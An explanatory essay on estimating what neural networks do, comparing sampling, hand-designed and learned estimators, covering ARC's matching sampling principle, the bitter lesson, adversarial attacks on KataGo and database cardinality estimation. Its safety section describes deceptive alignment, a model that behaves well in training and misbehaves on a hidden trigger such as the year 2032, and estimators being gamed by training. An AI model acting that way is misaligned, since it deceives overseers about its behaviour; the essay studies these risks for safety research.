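# The bitter lesson and heuristic estimation of neural networks: will learned estimators beat hand-designed ones?

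## Three ways to estimate what a neural network does

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into an output by arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. Anyone who has the weights can compute the exact output for a single input. It is harder to find the average output over a whole population of inputs, or how often the network produces a very rare output. An exact answer would require running the network on every possible input, and there are far too many. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that returns a best guess at such a quantity without proving that the guess is right.

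People build these estimators in three ways. They can run the network on random inputs and average the results, which is called sampling or the Monte Carlo method. They can derive formulas from the network's structure and apply them to its weights, which gives a hand-designed estimator. Or they can collect many networks with their correct answers and fit a model that predicts the answer from the network, which gives a learned estimator. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" claims that general methods using more computation end up beating methods built from human knowledge, which seems to favour learned estimators over hand-designed ones.

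Much of the work on the subject comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies the theory of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Its *Research update* on heuristic estimators illustrates a best guess with a small example. The task is to add up the sixth decimal digits of the twenty square roots from √101 to √120. Before computing any square roots, a sensible guess for each digit is 4.5, so the guess for the sum is 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which moves the guess to 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which moves it back to 90. After twenty such steps, the guess is the exact sum. None of the earlier guesses comes with a proof about the total, but each is reasonable given the work done so far. ARC hopes to make similar estimates for neural networks. It considers tight formal proofs about large models out of reach, and the networks' structure may be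 too complicated for a person to follow.

### One neuron

Take a neuron in the first layer of a network. It computes a weighted sum z of the inputs and passes on max(z, 0), an operation with the name ReLU (rectified linear unit). If the inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, then z is normal too, with mean 0 and a standard deviation s equal to the length of the neuron's weight vector. The average output is one integral:

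$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z,0)] = \int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2s^2}}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399\,s.$$

That is the hand-designed estimator for this case. It is exact, and computing s from the weights takes about as much arithmetic as running the neuron once. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula at least as far back as a 1999 paper by Frey and Hinton.

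Sampling converges to the same mean, but slowly. The output has variance s²(1/2 − 1/(2π)), about 0.341s², so a single run typically misses the mean by about 0.584s. An average over N runs has a standard error of 0.584s/√N. With 10,000 runs that is about 0.006s, or 1.5% of the answer, and each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many runs.

Now suppose that somebody doesn't know the integral but has a thousand neurons with different values of s. They estimate each neuron's mean with 10,000 samples, plot the means against s and fit a straight line through the origin. The errors in the thousand labels largely cancel, and the slope should land within about 0.0002 of the true 0.399. Each new neuron then costs one multiplication. So a learned estimator can be more accurate than the sampling that supplied its labels, since it pools the effort spent on many networks. (The straight line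 was a human choice, though. A more flexible curve, fitted only to neurons with s between 1 and 2, might be excellent there and badly wrong at s = 50, and nothing in the fit would give a warning.)

Sampling means running the network on some inputs and assuming that they are representative of the rest. When the inputs are drawn at random, probability theory justifies this assumption for any network, which is why sampling is the default.

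A hand-designed estimator assumes something about structure, here that z is normal. This is true in the first layer but only approximately true in the second, where the inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative and depend on one another. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2026 algorithm is designed to carry the estimate through many layers. Ignoring such dependence can cause large errors even in tiny cases. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a circuit that outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Treating the two halves as independent gives an average of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both halves.

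A learned estimator relies on the next network resembling the ones in its training set. It also needs a training set, and Alignment Research Center's *WhestBench 2026* is a published example that pairs small networks with the average activation of every neuron. No closed formula exists for those averages, so the organisers of the contest that uses the dataset got their reference values by running each network on a large pool of random inputs, according to AIcrowd, the contest platform. In practice, estimators also combine methods. A hybrid might use a formula for most of the answer and a fitted correction or a few samples for the rest.

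### Comparing estimators fairly

An estimator can miss in two ways. Its answers may scatter from one attempt to the next, and the variance measures that scatter. Or they may be off in the same direction every time, and the average miss is the bias. The usual score, mean squared error (MSE), combines them:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2.$$

Plain sampling has no bias, so all of its error is variance, which falls in proportion to 1/N for N samples. A fixed formula returns the same number every time it is applied to a given network, so any error is bias, and running the formula again doesn't reduce it.

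The ranking therefore depends on the budget. Suppose a formula for the neuron above were wrong by a constant 0.001s. Its squared error would be 0.000001s², and sampling would need about 340,000 runs to match it. With a budget for more runs than that, sampling would be more accurate than the formula unless somebody refined the formula.

For this reason, Wu and colleagues compare methods at equal numbers of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. They also divide each method's MSE by the variance of a single run, so that averaging N samples scores exactly 1/N. An estimator that scores 1/100,000 is as accurate as averaging 100,000 samples, and it is more efficient than sampling if it uses fewer FLOPs than 100,000 runs of the network. Evaluating a learned estimator also requires deciding whether to count the computation spent on labels and training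 or only the computation for each new estimate.

### Rare outputs

Estimating a probability is a case of estimating an average output. Let C be a function that returns 1 if an output has some property and 0 otherwise. The probability of the property is then the average of C over the inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) define it this way in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and point out that a formal C can express a wide range of properties. For example, "the model writes buggy code" becomes a formal event if C passes the code to a second language model and returns 1 whenever that model reports a bug.

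Sampling struggles here, and the reason takes three lines of algebra. If the event has probability p, then C has variance p(1 − p). The average of n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

*Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the general rule that estimating a rare event's probability p with a relative error of δ requires n = 1/(pδ²) runs. A relative error of 10% therefore requires 100/p runs, which is a hundred million for a one-in-a-million event.

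With fewer runs, the estimate is usually zero. In a worked example, *Stochastic Simulation and Monte Carlo Method* (2025) estimates how often a standard normal variable falls below −4.5, which happens about 3.4 times in a million. Every attempt with up to 100,000 samples returned 0, and even ten million gave a poor estimate. A zero provides very little information, since it is as consistent with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ as with one of 10⁻²⁰. Sampling can even have a larger mean squared error than always answering zero. For an event with probability p, the error is about p/n with n samples and p² when always answering zero, so sampling is worse when p is below 1/n.

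Importance sampling partly solves the problem of rare events by drawing inputs from a different distribution, under which the events are common, and reweighting the results to correct for the change. But this requires finding inputs that cause the events, which can be impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton's example is a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the scrambled result as random.

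Learned estimators face the same difficulty earlier, when their training labels are produced. Wu and Hilton ran about four billion random inputs for each combination of model and input distribution to get reference answers, and they tested no probability below 10⁻⁹. Nobody can get the right answers for much rarer events by sampling, so a learned estimator would have to extrapolate from more common events or take its labels from a hand-designed estimator.

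What structure can buy is clearest in an example from *Competing with sampling*. Suppose that a catastrophic output requires three conditions to hold at once, that each holds for one input in a million, and that someone has worked out from the weights that the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one such output by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, 3 million in all. (These are the counts at which one expects a single hit. For 10% accuracy both budgets grow by a factor of a hundred or more, and the ratio between them stays above 10¹¹.)

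But the estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. If the other two always held whenever the first did, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Running a few million samples of the whole system would probably reveal the error.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC has stated the hope behind this example as a conjecture, called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is roughly that a mechanistic estimator can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well and with the same amount of computation. ARC calls an estimator "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, but the term has no formal definition yet.

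The exact statement brings in one more object, an explanation π. This is a string of bits that describes the structure of the network, is no longer than roughly the list of weights, and need not make sense to a human reader. Write M for the network and N for a number of samples. For every architecture there should exist an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights a short π, such that for every N the estimator takes no more time than N runs of the network, up to a constant factor, is mechanistic, and satisfies

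$$\left(G - \mathbb{E}[M]\right)^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}[M]}{N},$$

where the right-hand side is the expected squared error of N samples. As it stands this has a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC's repair is to give the network a second input, a context, and to score the estimator on average over random contexts. A short π can't list the answers for all of them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supports the principle with the example of a circuit with 100 input bits whose output should average 0.5 on a naive analysis but actually averages 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. A gap that size over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs can't be luck, so something in the circuit must cause it. Some gates might reuse the same inputs, in which case π can include that fact. Or the output might depend only on the first ten bits and happen to be 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations.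 Then π can list those bits, and the estimator can check the combinations one by one. With time for only 512 checks, it would do slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is limited to matching sampling. ARC expects large gains in networks with a lot of structure, especially trained ones.

The weak point is the step from "not luck" to "has a short explanation", which ARC supports with intuition but no general proof. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold, since it would imply that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, Hilton (2025) said that ARC had not shown the principle to hold in realistic transformers, the networks behind today's language models. He added that someone may have to point out the structure to the estimator, as with a deliberately hidden backdoor.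 So a good explanation may exist but be of little help because nobody can find it.

### Why ARC wants such estimates

ARC is interested in this problem because of AI safety. *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple training scheme in which developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for input distributions on which the model triggers it as often as possible, and train the model to trigger it less. Even with a perfect detector, the scheme needs an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe at every step, and the arithmetic above shows that sampling can't provide one when catastrophes are rare.

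Failures that are rare in training may still matter in deployment. Wu and Hilton note that a deployed system may handle far more inputs than it saw in training, and that the world or an attacker may supply inputs that almost never appeared in training. The hardest case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it infers that it is in training. Hilton gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032, and misbehaves once it is. Testers could forge newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might detect the inconsistencies. An estimator that works from the weights would need only a broad distribution of inputs that includes the trigger somewhere and leaves the convincing details random.

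Developers could then train a model directly against the estimate, so that it learns to avoid a disaster that never came up in training. This prospect is distant. The methods in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* depend on the weights being random and untrained, and the paper describes trained networks as the much harder step.

The safety motive also doesn't settle which family of estimator should win. In its 2026 *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) bets on mechanistic methods but accepts any method, reasoning that one should use whatever performs best. If Sutton's bitter lesson applies here, estimators fitted to data will eventually replace the ones people derive. It is unclear whether the lesson does apply to neural networks, or whether safety estimates need robustness and guarantees that the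 contests in his essay didn't test.

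## The bitter lesson, and what its tests scored

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this mostly to the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation they have will stay fixed, in which case the natural way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available, and the programs that can use it perform better.

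Sutton names two kinds of method, search and learning, that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. A search program tries many possibilities, such as sequences of moves in a game, and keeps the best. A learning program fits its parameters to data or to its own experience. In his account, researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then progress levels off, and eventually somebody overtakes them with search and learning on a larger scale.

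Sutton grants that knowledge and computation needn't compete. He thinks they do in practice because time spent on one leaves less for the other, researchers get attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

### Four contests

Sutton draws his evidence from four fields. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 using massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, programs won at Go by combining search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to judge who is ahead. In both chess and Go, the score was the number of games won.

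In speech recognition, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences, and did much more computation. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later went further in the same direction. The usual score in this field is the word error rate:

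$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{words substituted} + \text{words dropped} + \text{words inserted}}{\text{words actually spoken}}.$$

Early computer vision programs looked for edges, simple solids or hand-designed local features. Deep networks replaced them, and according to Sutton these networks keep only convolution (applying the same small filter all over the image) and a few invariances. The standard score for object recognition is classification accuracy, the share of test images labelled correctly.

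All of these scores are averages over the cases that happened to come up. One misclassified image in ten thousand lowers a classifier's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, whatever the image shows. The games had real opponents, but a human champion plays a few games and can't run millions of experiments on the program beforehand. The right answer was also never in doubt, since the rules of a game decide who won, and people can check what was said in a recording or shown in an image.

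Michael Nielsen, a scientist who calls himself a non-expert outsider to the debate, points out in his notes on the essay that chess is a less clear example than it seems, because Deep Blue combined search with human knowledge. It evaluated about 200 million positions per second at its peak, but it judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of them drawn from chess experts. One feature concerned rooks whose path is blocked by a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

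AlphaZero, a later program by DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and had no features of this kind. Nielsen accepts that it supports Sutton, but he objects that "ultimately" in Sutton's thesis could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses, without evidence, that in 1997 Deep Blue would have trounced a system built on AlphaZero's principles.

Developers also used human knowledge in Go programs after AlphaZero. KataGo, an open-source program, learns by self-play too, but its developer gave it some hand-engineered inputs, such as a marker for stones that an opponent can capture in a "ladder", a common tactical sequence. He also trained it to predict extra quantities, such as who will own each point of the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) credits these changes together with improving efficiency by several orders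 of magnitude over earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo. It isn't clear how much of that improvement came from knowledge of Go and how much from better training methods.

### From the essay to estimators

Sutton doesn't discuss estimating what a neural network does. The claim that his essay favors learned estimators is mostly implied, and nobody seems to have defended it at length in print. The Alignment Research Center has its own reasons for deducing estimates from a network's structure, and doesn't present them as a reply to Sutton. An argument that learned estimators will beat hand-designed ones would need something like the following four premises.

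1. Computation will keep getting cheaper, and learned estimators will gain more from it than hand-designed ones. This fails if the growth stalls, or if the other families gain just as much.
2. Training examples are plentiful. This fails if the networks, or the right answers about them, are too expensive to produce in bulk.
3. The score measures what people want from the estimator. This fails if the score is an average, while the estimator's users depend on cases that barely affect the average or that somebody selected to cause an error.
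4. Estimating a network's behaviour resembles chess, Go, speech and vision. This fails if people can write down exact and useful mathematics about networks, as they never could about good chess positions.

The premise about computation is weaker than it looks, because more computation can also help sampling and hand-designed estimators. Computation will probably keep getting cheaper. Nielsen guesses that computation per unit of cost may grow by another factor of a million over the next few decades, even with Moore's law slowing down. Plain sampling improves with more computation and requires no knowledge of the network, so by Sutton's criteria it is about as general as a method can be. For hand-designed estimators, ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of the group's researchers, describes an algorithm that tracks cumulants (numbers such as the mean and the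 variance that describe a distribution's shape) from layer to layer. For most settings of the weights, tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate.

The networks being estimated can also grow as computation gets cheaper, whereas a chess board stayed at 64 squares as computers got faster. Suppose that computation becomes a hundred times cheaper and developers respond by building networks that take a hundred times as much computation to run. The same money then buys the same number of runs as before, so sampling is no more accurate. A learned estimator would have to read a hundred times as many weights, and each label in its training set would take a hundred times as much computation to produce. The comparison therefore depends on how each family's accuracy scales with the size of the network, and Sutton's cases offer little guidance on that.

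The supply of training examples for a learned estimator depends on the type of network. Go was the ideal case, because a program can play itself indefinitely and the rules determine who won each game. Small random networks are nearly as good, since anyone can draw new weights and get a fairly accurate label by sampling, although sampling stops giving usable labels for very rare events. For large trained networks, every example requires its own training run. Training a hundred thousand frontier models to fit an estimator is impractical, so the estimator would have to learn from small models and extrapolate to large ones.

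The most interesting of the four questions is whether estimation resembles the past cases. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, an introduction to a reprint of Sutton's essay, the economist DeLong (2025) asks which problems computation plus general methods will keep winning on, and which they won't. Nielsen has some candidates for the second group. He writes that algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more to progress in integer factorization than Moore's law has. Nobody uses deep learning to build pocket calculators either. Nielsen thinks that dismissing these examples as not being AI problems defines the difficulty away, because it reserves the word "AI" for the problems on which human understanding has failed.

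He also quotes two researchers who use machine learning in science. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist, says that some problems in lattice field theory (a way of simulating subatomic physics on a grid) are close to hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable when the symmetries are built in. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind says the lesson applies more strongly in fields where people know little about the problem or can't easily express what they know mathematically.

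Rezende's remark divides the estimation problem in two. For a random network, domain knowledge is strong. The weights come from a known distribution, the arithmetic of each layer is known, and the formula for a single neuron is an integral that a student can do. This is mathematical knowledge, unlike a grandmaster's judgment about chess, so Sutton's warning against building in "how we think we think" doesn't obviously apply to it.

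Domain knowledge about trained networks is weak because people know every weight but have no general theory of the structure that training creates. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that researchers should build only the methods that find this complexity. The Alignment Research Center partly agrees, since the explanations it wants to use don't have to make sense to humans. If the bitter lesson applies anywhere in this field, it probably applies to finding such explanations. It is less relevant to formulas for random weights, where the mathematics is already good.

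That leaves the question of the score, and for this there is direct evidence.

### Superhuman Go programs and their blind spots

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network has a policy output, which suggests moves, and a value output, which estimates the probability of winning from the current position. The value output is a learned heuristic estimator. Calculating the exact answer would require working through every possible continuation, so the network is trained to approximate it from the results of self-play games. KataGo then uses tree search to look ahead. Search is measured in "visits" per move, and Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

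The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights. It started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because a random player would lose every game and learn slowly, the researchers started it against older, weaker versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they made the opponent harder, first by using stronger versions and then by giving KataGo more search.

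The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

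They then trained a new adversary against the patched version, and it found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

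The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot an enormous head start of nine stones. Without retraining, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

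A value network can have a low average error despite a blind spot like this. Suppose that it is perfect except on one family of positions, where it gives a 99% chance of winning to the side that is about to lose. Its squared error there is 0.99², or about 0.98. If one position in a million belongs to this family, the blind spot adds only about 0.000001 to the mean squared error, which no ordinary test will detect. But if an opponent can steer every game into the family, the squared error will be about 0.98 in the positions that decide the game.

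KataGo's developers responded quickly, and from December 2022 they started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation of the same attack.

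Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed up with three defences. They judged robustness by three standards that ordinary tournaments don't measure: whether the program makes losing blunders that a human wouldn't, how much computation an attacker needs for training, and whether the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching for longer.

The first defence was KataGo's own, with more than twice as much training on attack positions as before. The second was a nine-round arms race. In each round, a defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against that defender. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case convolution caused the weakness. The researchers had to train this program themselves, and it reached roughly the level of top human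 players at 32,768 visits.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | cyclic | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
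| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | "gift" (non-cyclic) | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Defender after nine rounds | ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Defender after nine rounds | separately trained cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Defender after nine rounds | separately trained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
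| Vision transformer | cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones in a position where the rules against repetition stopped it from taking one back. Nearly all the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. Human players see only minor differences between these variations and can defend against each about equally easily, but the defended networks didn't generalise from one to the next. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits used less than 5% as much computation as the defender.

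These results count heavily against the premise that the score measures what people want, because Go should have been a favourable case for it. The programs are far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and each program trained through self-play against an opponent that was trying to win. Making the programs stronger on average still didn't remove a weakness that an amateur can learn to avoid.

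But they don't show that learned systems can never be robust. More search made attacks harder, and so did the arms race, as the fall from 81% to 4% shows. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. Their bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence. More computation can help with that, so Sutton could cite it in support of his view.

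The results also don't show that hand-designed systems do better. The handmade rule about passing stopped the attack it was made for, but it didn't help against the ring attack, which nobody had foreseen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays opponents as strong as itself may never explore certain positions. An estimator fitted to labelled networks wouldn't have that problem, though it could have others.

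For estimators, the closest parallel to the Go adversary is training a network against an estimate of its failures, as ARC hopes to do. Training would then search for weights that give a low estimate, and it could find either weights that make the network safe or weights whose failures the estimator underestimates.

### Guessing the size of a database query

Databases provide a case closer to estimation itself. A database can often run the same query in several ways, and which is fastest depends on how many rows each step returns. The software therefore estimates the number of rows before running the query, which database researchers call cardinality estimation.

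Traditional estimators rely on compact summaries, such as a histogram of each column, and on simple assumptions about how the columns relate. Take a table of a million people in which 2% live in Norway and 1% live in Oslo. An estimator that treats country and city as independent will expect 0.02 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 200 people who live in both. The right answer is 10,000, since everybody in Oslo is in Norway. The usual measure is the Q-error, the factor by which an estimate is off in either direction:

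$$\text{Q-error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{estimate}}{\text{truth}}, \frac{\text{truth}}{\text{estimate}}\right).$$

Here it is 50. Learned estimators can avoid such mistakes by inferring the dependence from data. Some fit the joint distribution of the columns, and others fit a map from past queries to their row counts.

*Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (2020) compared five learned methods with nine traditional ones on four real datasets. The learned methods were more accurate on data that didn't change, though they were often slow to train and run. They couldn't keep up when the data changed quickly, and produced large errors. They did better with slower changes, but none of them was consistently the best.

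*Updateable Data-Driven Cardinality Estimator with Bounded Q-error* (2024) explains why learned estimators are hard to update. If a model was trained on past queries, a change in the data can make all of its training labels wrong, so the queries have to be rerun and the model retrained. A model trained directly on the data spreads information about each row across all of its parameters, so there is no quick way to replace one row. Updating such a model takes much longer than updating a histogram, where only a few counts change.

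Learned estimators can also make large errors on data that hasn't changed. *LEARNT* (2026), which proposes an estimator with formal accuracy guarantees, tests a range of methods on queries that search for a pattern in text, such as every name containing "son". Most of these queries return few rows. Two of the learned methods, E2E and CLIQUE, had errors that tended to grow with the true number of rows, probably because large results were scarce in their training data. Errors on queries with large results can badly distort the database's choice of plan.

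But existing methods, including traditional ones, generally did poorly on queries with large results. PostgreSQL, a widely used database with a handmade estimator, had a low error on queries with 11 to 20 results because it usually guessed 11. An average over those queries alone would have made it look excellent.

The database results therefore support Sutton on accuracy when the data is fixed. The conditions suit learning well, because labels are easy to get by running the query and counting the results. The results also show that a good average can mislead when the data changes or when the important cases are rare in training. The first problem applies only partly to neural networks. An estimator that reads a network's weights gets the new weights after every training step, so it doesn't work from stale data as a query model does. It would still become unreliable if training gave the network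 weights unlike those of any network in the estimator's training set.

Nobody chooses the changes in a database to fool its estimator. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* makes a related distinction when it allows sampling to learn about the world but not about the model. Training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature in this way. On that view, a changing database is a mild test of an estimator, and the Go adversary is closer to the test that matters for safety.

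## First estimators for neural networks, 2020 to 2024

Researchers began building estimators for neural networks soon after Sutton's essay. In 2020, they built learned estimators by fitting models that predict an image classifier's accuracy from its weights. In 2022, ARC asked more generally how an algorithm could reason about any mathematical quantity without proving anything about it. In 2024, it tried some early methods on small language models.

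### Predicting accuracy from the weights

Researchers usually estimate a classifier's accuracy by sampling, which here means running the classifier on test images. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) tried to predict the accuracy without running the classifier.

They first trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks, 30,000 on each of four image datasets. Researchers now call such a collection a model zoo. Every network had the same architecture with 4,970 weights, but the training settings varied, including the optimiser, the learning rate and the share of the training images used. For each dataset, half of the networks served to fit the predictors and the other half to test them. The score was

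$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE of the predictor}}{\text{MSE of the best constant guess}},$$

so a perfect predictor scores 1, and one that is no better than guessing the average scores 0. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, which the researchers converted to greyscale. The predictor is a set of gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees.

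| What the predictor reads | Input numbers | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate only | 1 | 0.015 |
| All the training settings | 7 | 0.934 |
| Seven statistics of all the weights together | 7 | 0.914 |
| Weights of the last layer | 170 | 0.969 |
| All the weights | 4,970 | 0.970 |
| Seven statistics for each layer's weights and biases | 56 | 0.984 |

The seven statistics are the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles. Computing them separately for each layer gave the best predictor on all four datasets. So the best learned estimator of 2020 relied on features that people had chosen, even though the full list of weights contains the same information and more. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that a predictor with fewer inputs needs fewer training examples, and that their models probably couldn't compute quartiles from the weights.

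The researchers expected that running the classifier on held-out images would be a very strong baseline, but they left it out because they mainly wanted to understand training. As a rough comparison, suppose the accuracies in the zoo have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An R² of 0.984 then means a typical error of 10 × √0.016, or about 1.3 points. Testing a classifier on N images has a standard error of up to 50/√N points, so about 1,600 images would be enough to do as well. Reading 56 statistics takes much less compute than testing on that many images, if we exclude the compute used to train the 15,000 example networks.

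The predictors were less reliable on networks unlike their training examples. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that a predictor ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. On new networks from the same dataset, τ was between 0.85 and 0.93. On networks trained on a different dataset, it fell to between 0.60 and 0.80, and the predicted accuracies were often far off. Accuracy varied by dataset, with most of the networks for handwritten digits above 60% and the best CIFAR-10 network at only about 56%. A predictor whose only input is a network's weights has no information about which images the network will be tested on, except through the examples the predictor was fitted to.

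The researchers also tried a CIFAR-10 predictor on 216 much larger networks with a different architecture (ResNets). It ranked them by test accuracy with a τ of 0.28, 0.59 or 0.32, depending on the networks' width. Ignoring ties, that means it put between 64% and 80% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%.

### Why the order of the neurons doesn't matter

A weight-reading network takes the weights themselves as input, and it faces a problem that the statistics avoid. Consider a network with one hidden layer:

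$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1).$$

Suppose that somebody swaps two hidden neurons, moving each one's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights along with it. The last layer adds up the same contributions in a different order, so the output is the same. In general, if P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

$$W_2P^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(PW_1x + Pb_1) = W_2P^{\top}P\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x + b_1) = f(x),$$

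because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and Pᵀ undoes P. Each classifier in the 2020 zoo had three layers of 16 filters, and each layer can be ordered in 16! ways, or about 2 × 10¹³. So about 10⁴⁰ different lists of weights describe the same function.

An estimator should give the same answer for all of these lists. A model that treats the weights as a plain list has to learn this from examples. Means and quartiles don't depend on the order of the weights, which may be another reason they worked so well. But they discard information about which neuron connects to which.

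ReLU networks without biases have another symmetry of this kind, since multiplying all their weights by a positive number leaves their classifications unchanged. But when Unterthiner and colleagues multiplied weights by 0.1 or 0.001, the predicted accuracy changed by more than 11 percentage points on average. Rescaling the weights would therefore have been an easy way to fool their estimator.

From 2023, researchers designed layers with the symmetry under neuron reordering built in, but each model could handle only one architecture. Graph metanetworks removed this restriction in 2024. They represent each neuron as a node that carries its bias, and each weight as an edge. A learned function computes a message along every edge, and each node adds up the messages it receives. Because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, reordering the neurons doesn't change the final prediction.

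Such a model can imitate running the network, since adding up messages resembles adding up weighted inputs. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space*, point out a flaw in the usual version, which updates all the layers at once. For example, if two layers have one neuron each, with weights 3 and 5 and biases 2 and 1, the right output for an input x, ignoring the ReLU, is 1 + 5(2 + 3x). In the first round of messages, the second neuron already receives 5 × 2 = 10 from the first neuron's bias. A natural second round adds the complete message, 5(2 + 3x), which counts that 10 again and gives 11 + 5(2 + 3x). Their model avoids this by processing the layers in order, as the network does.

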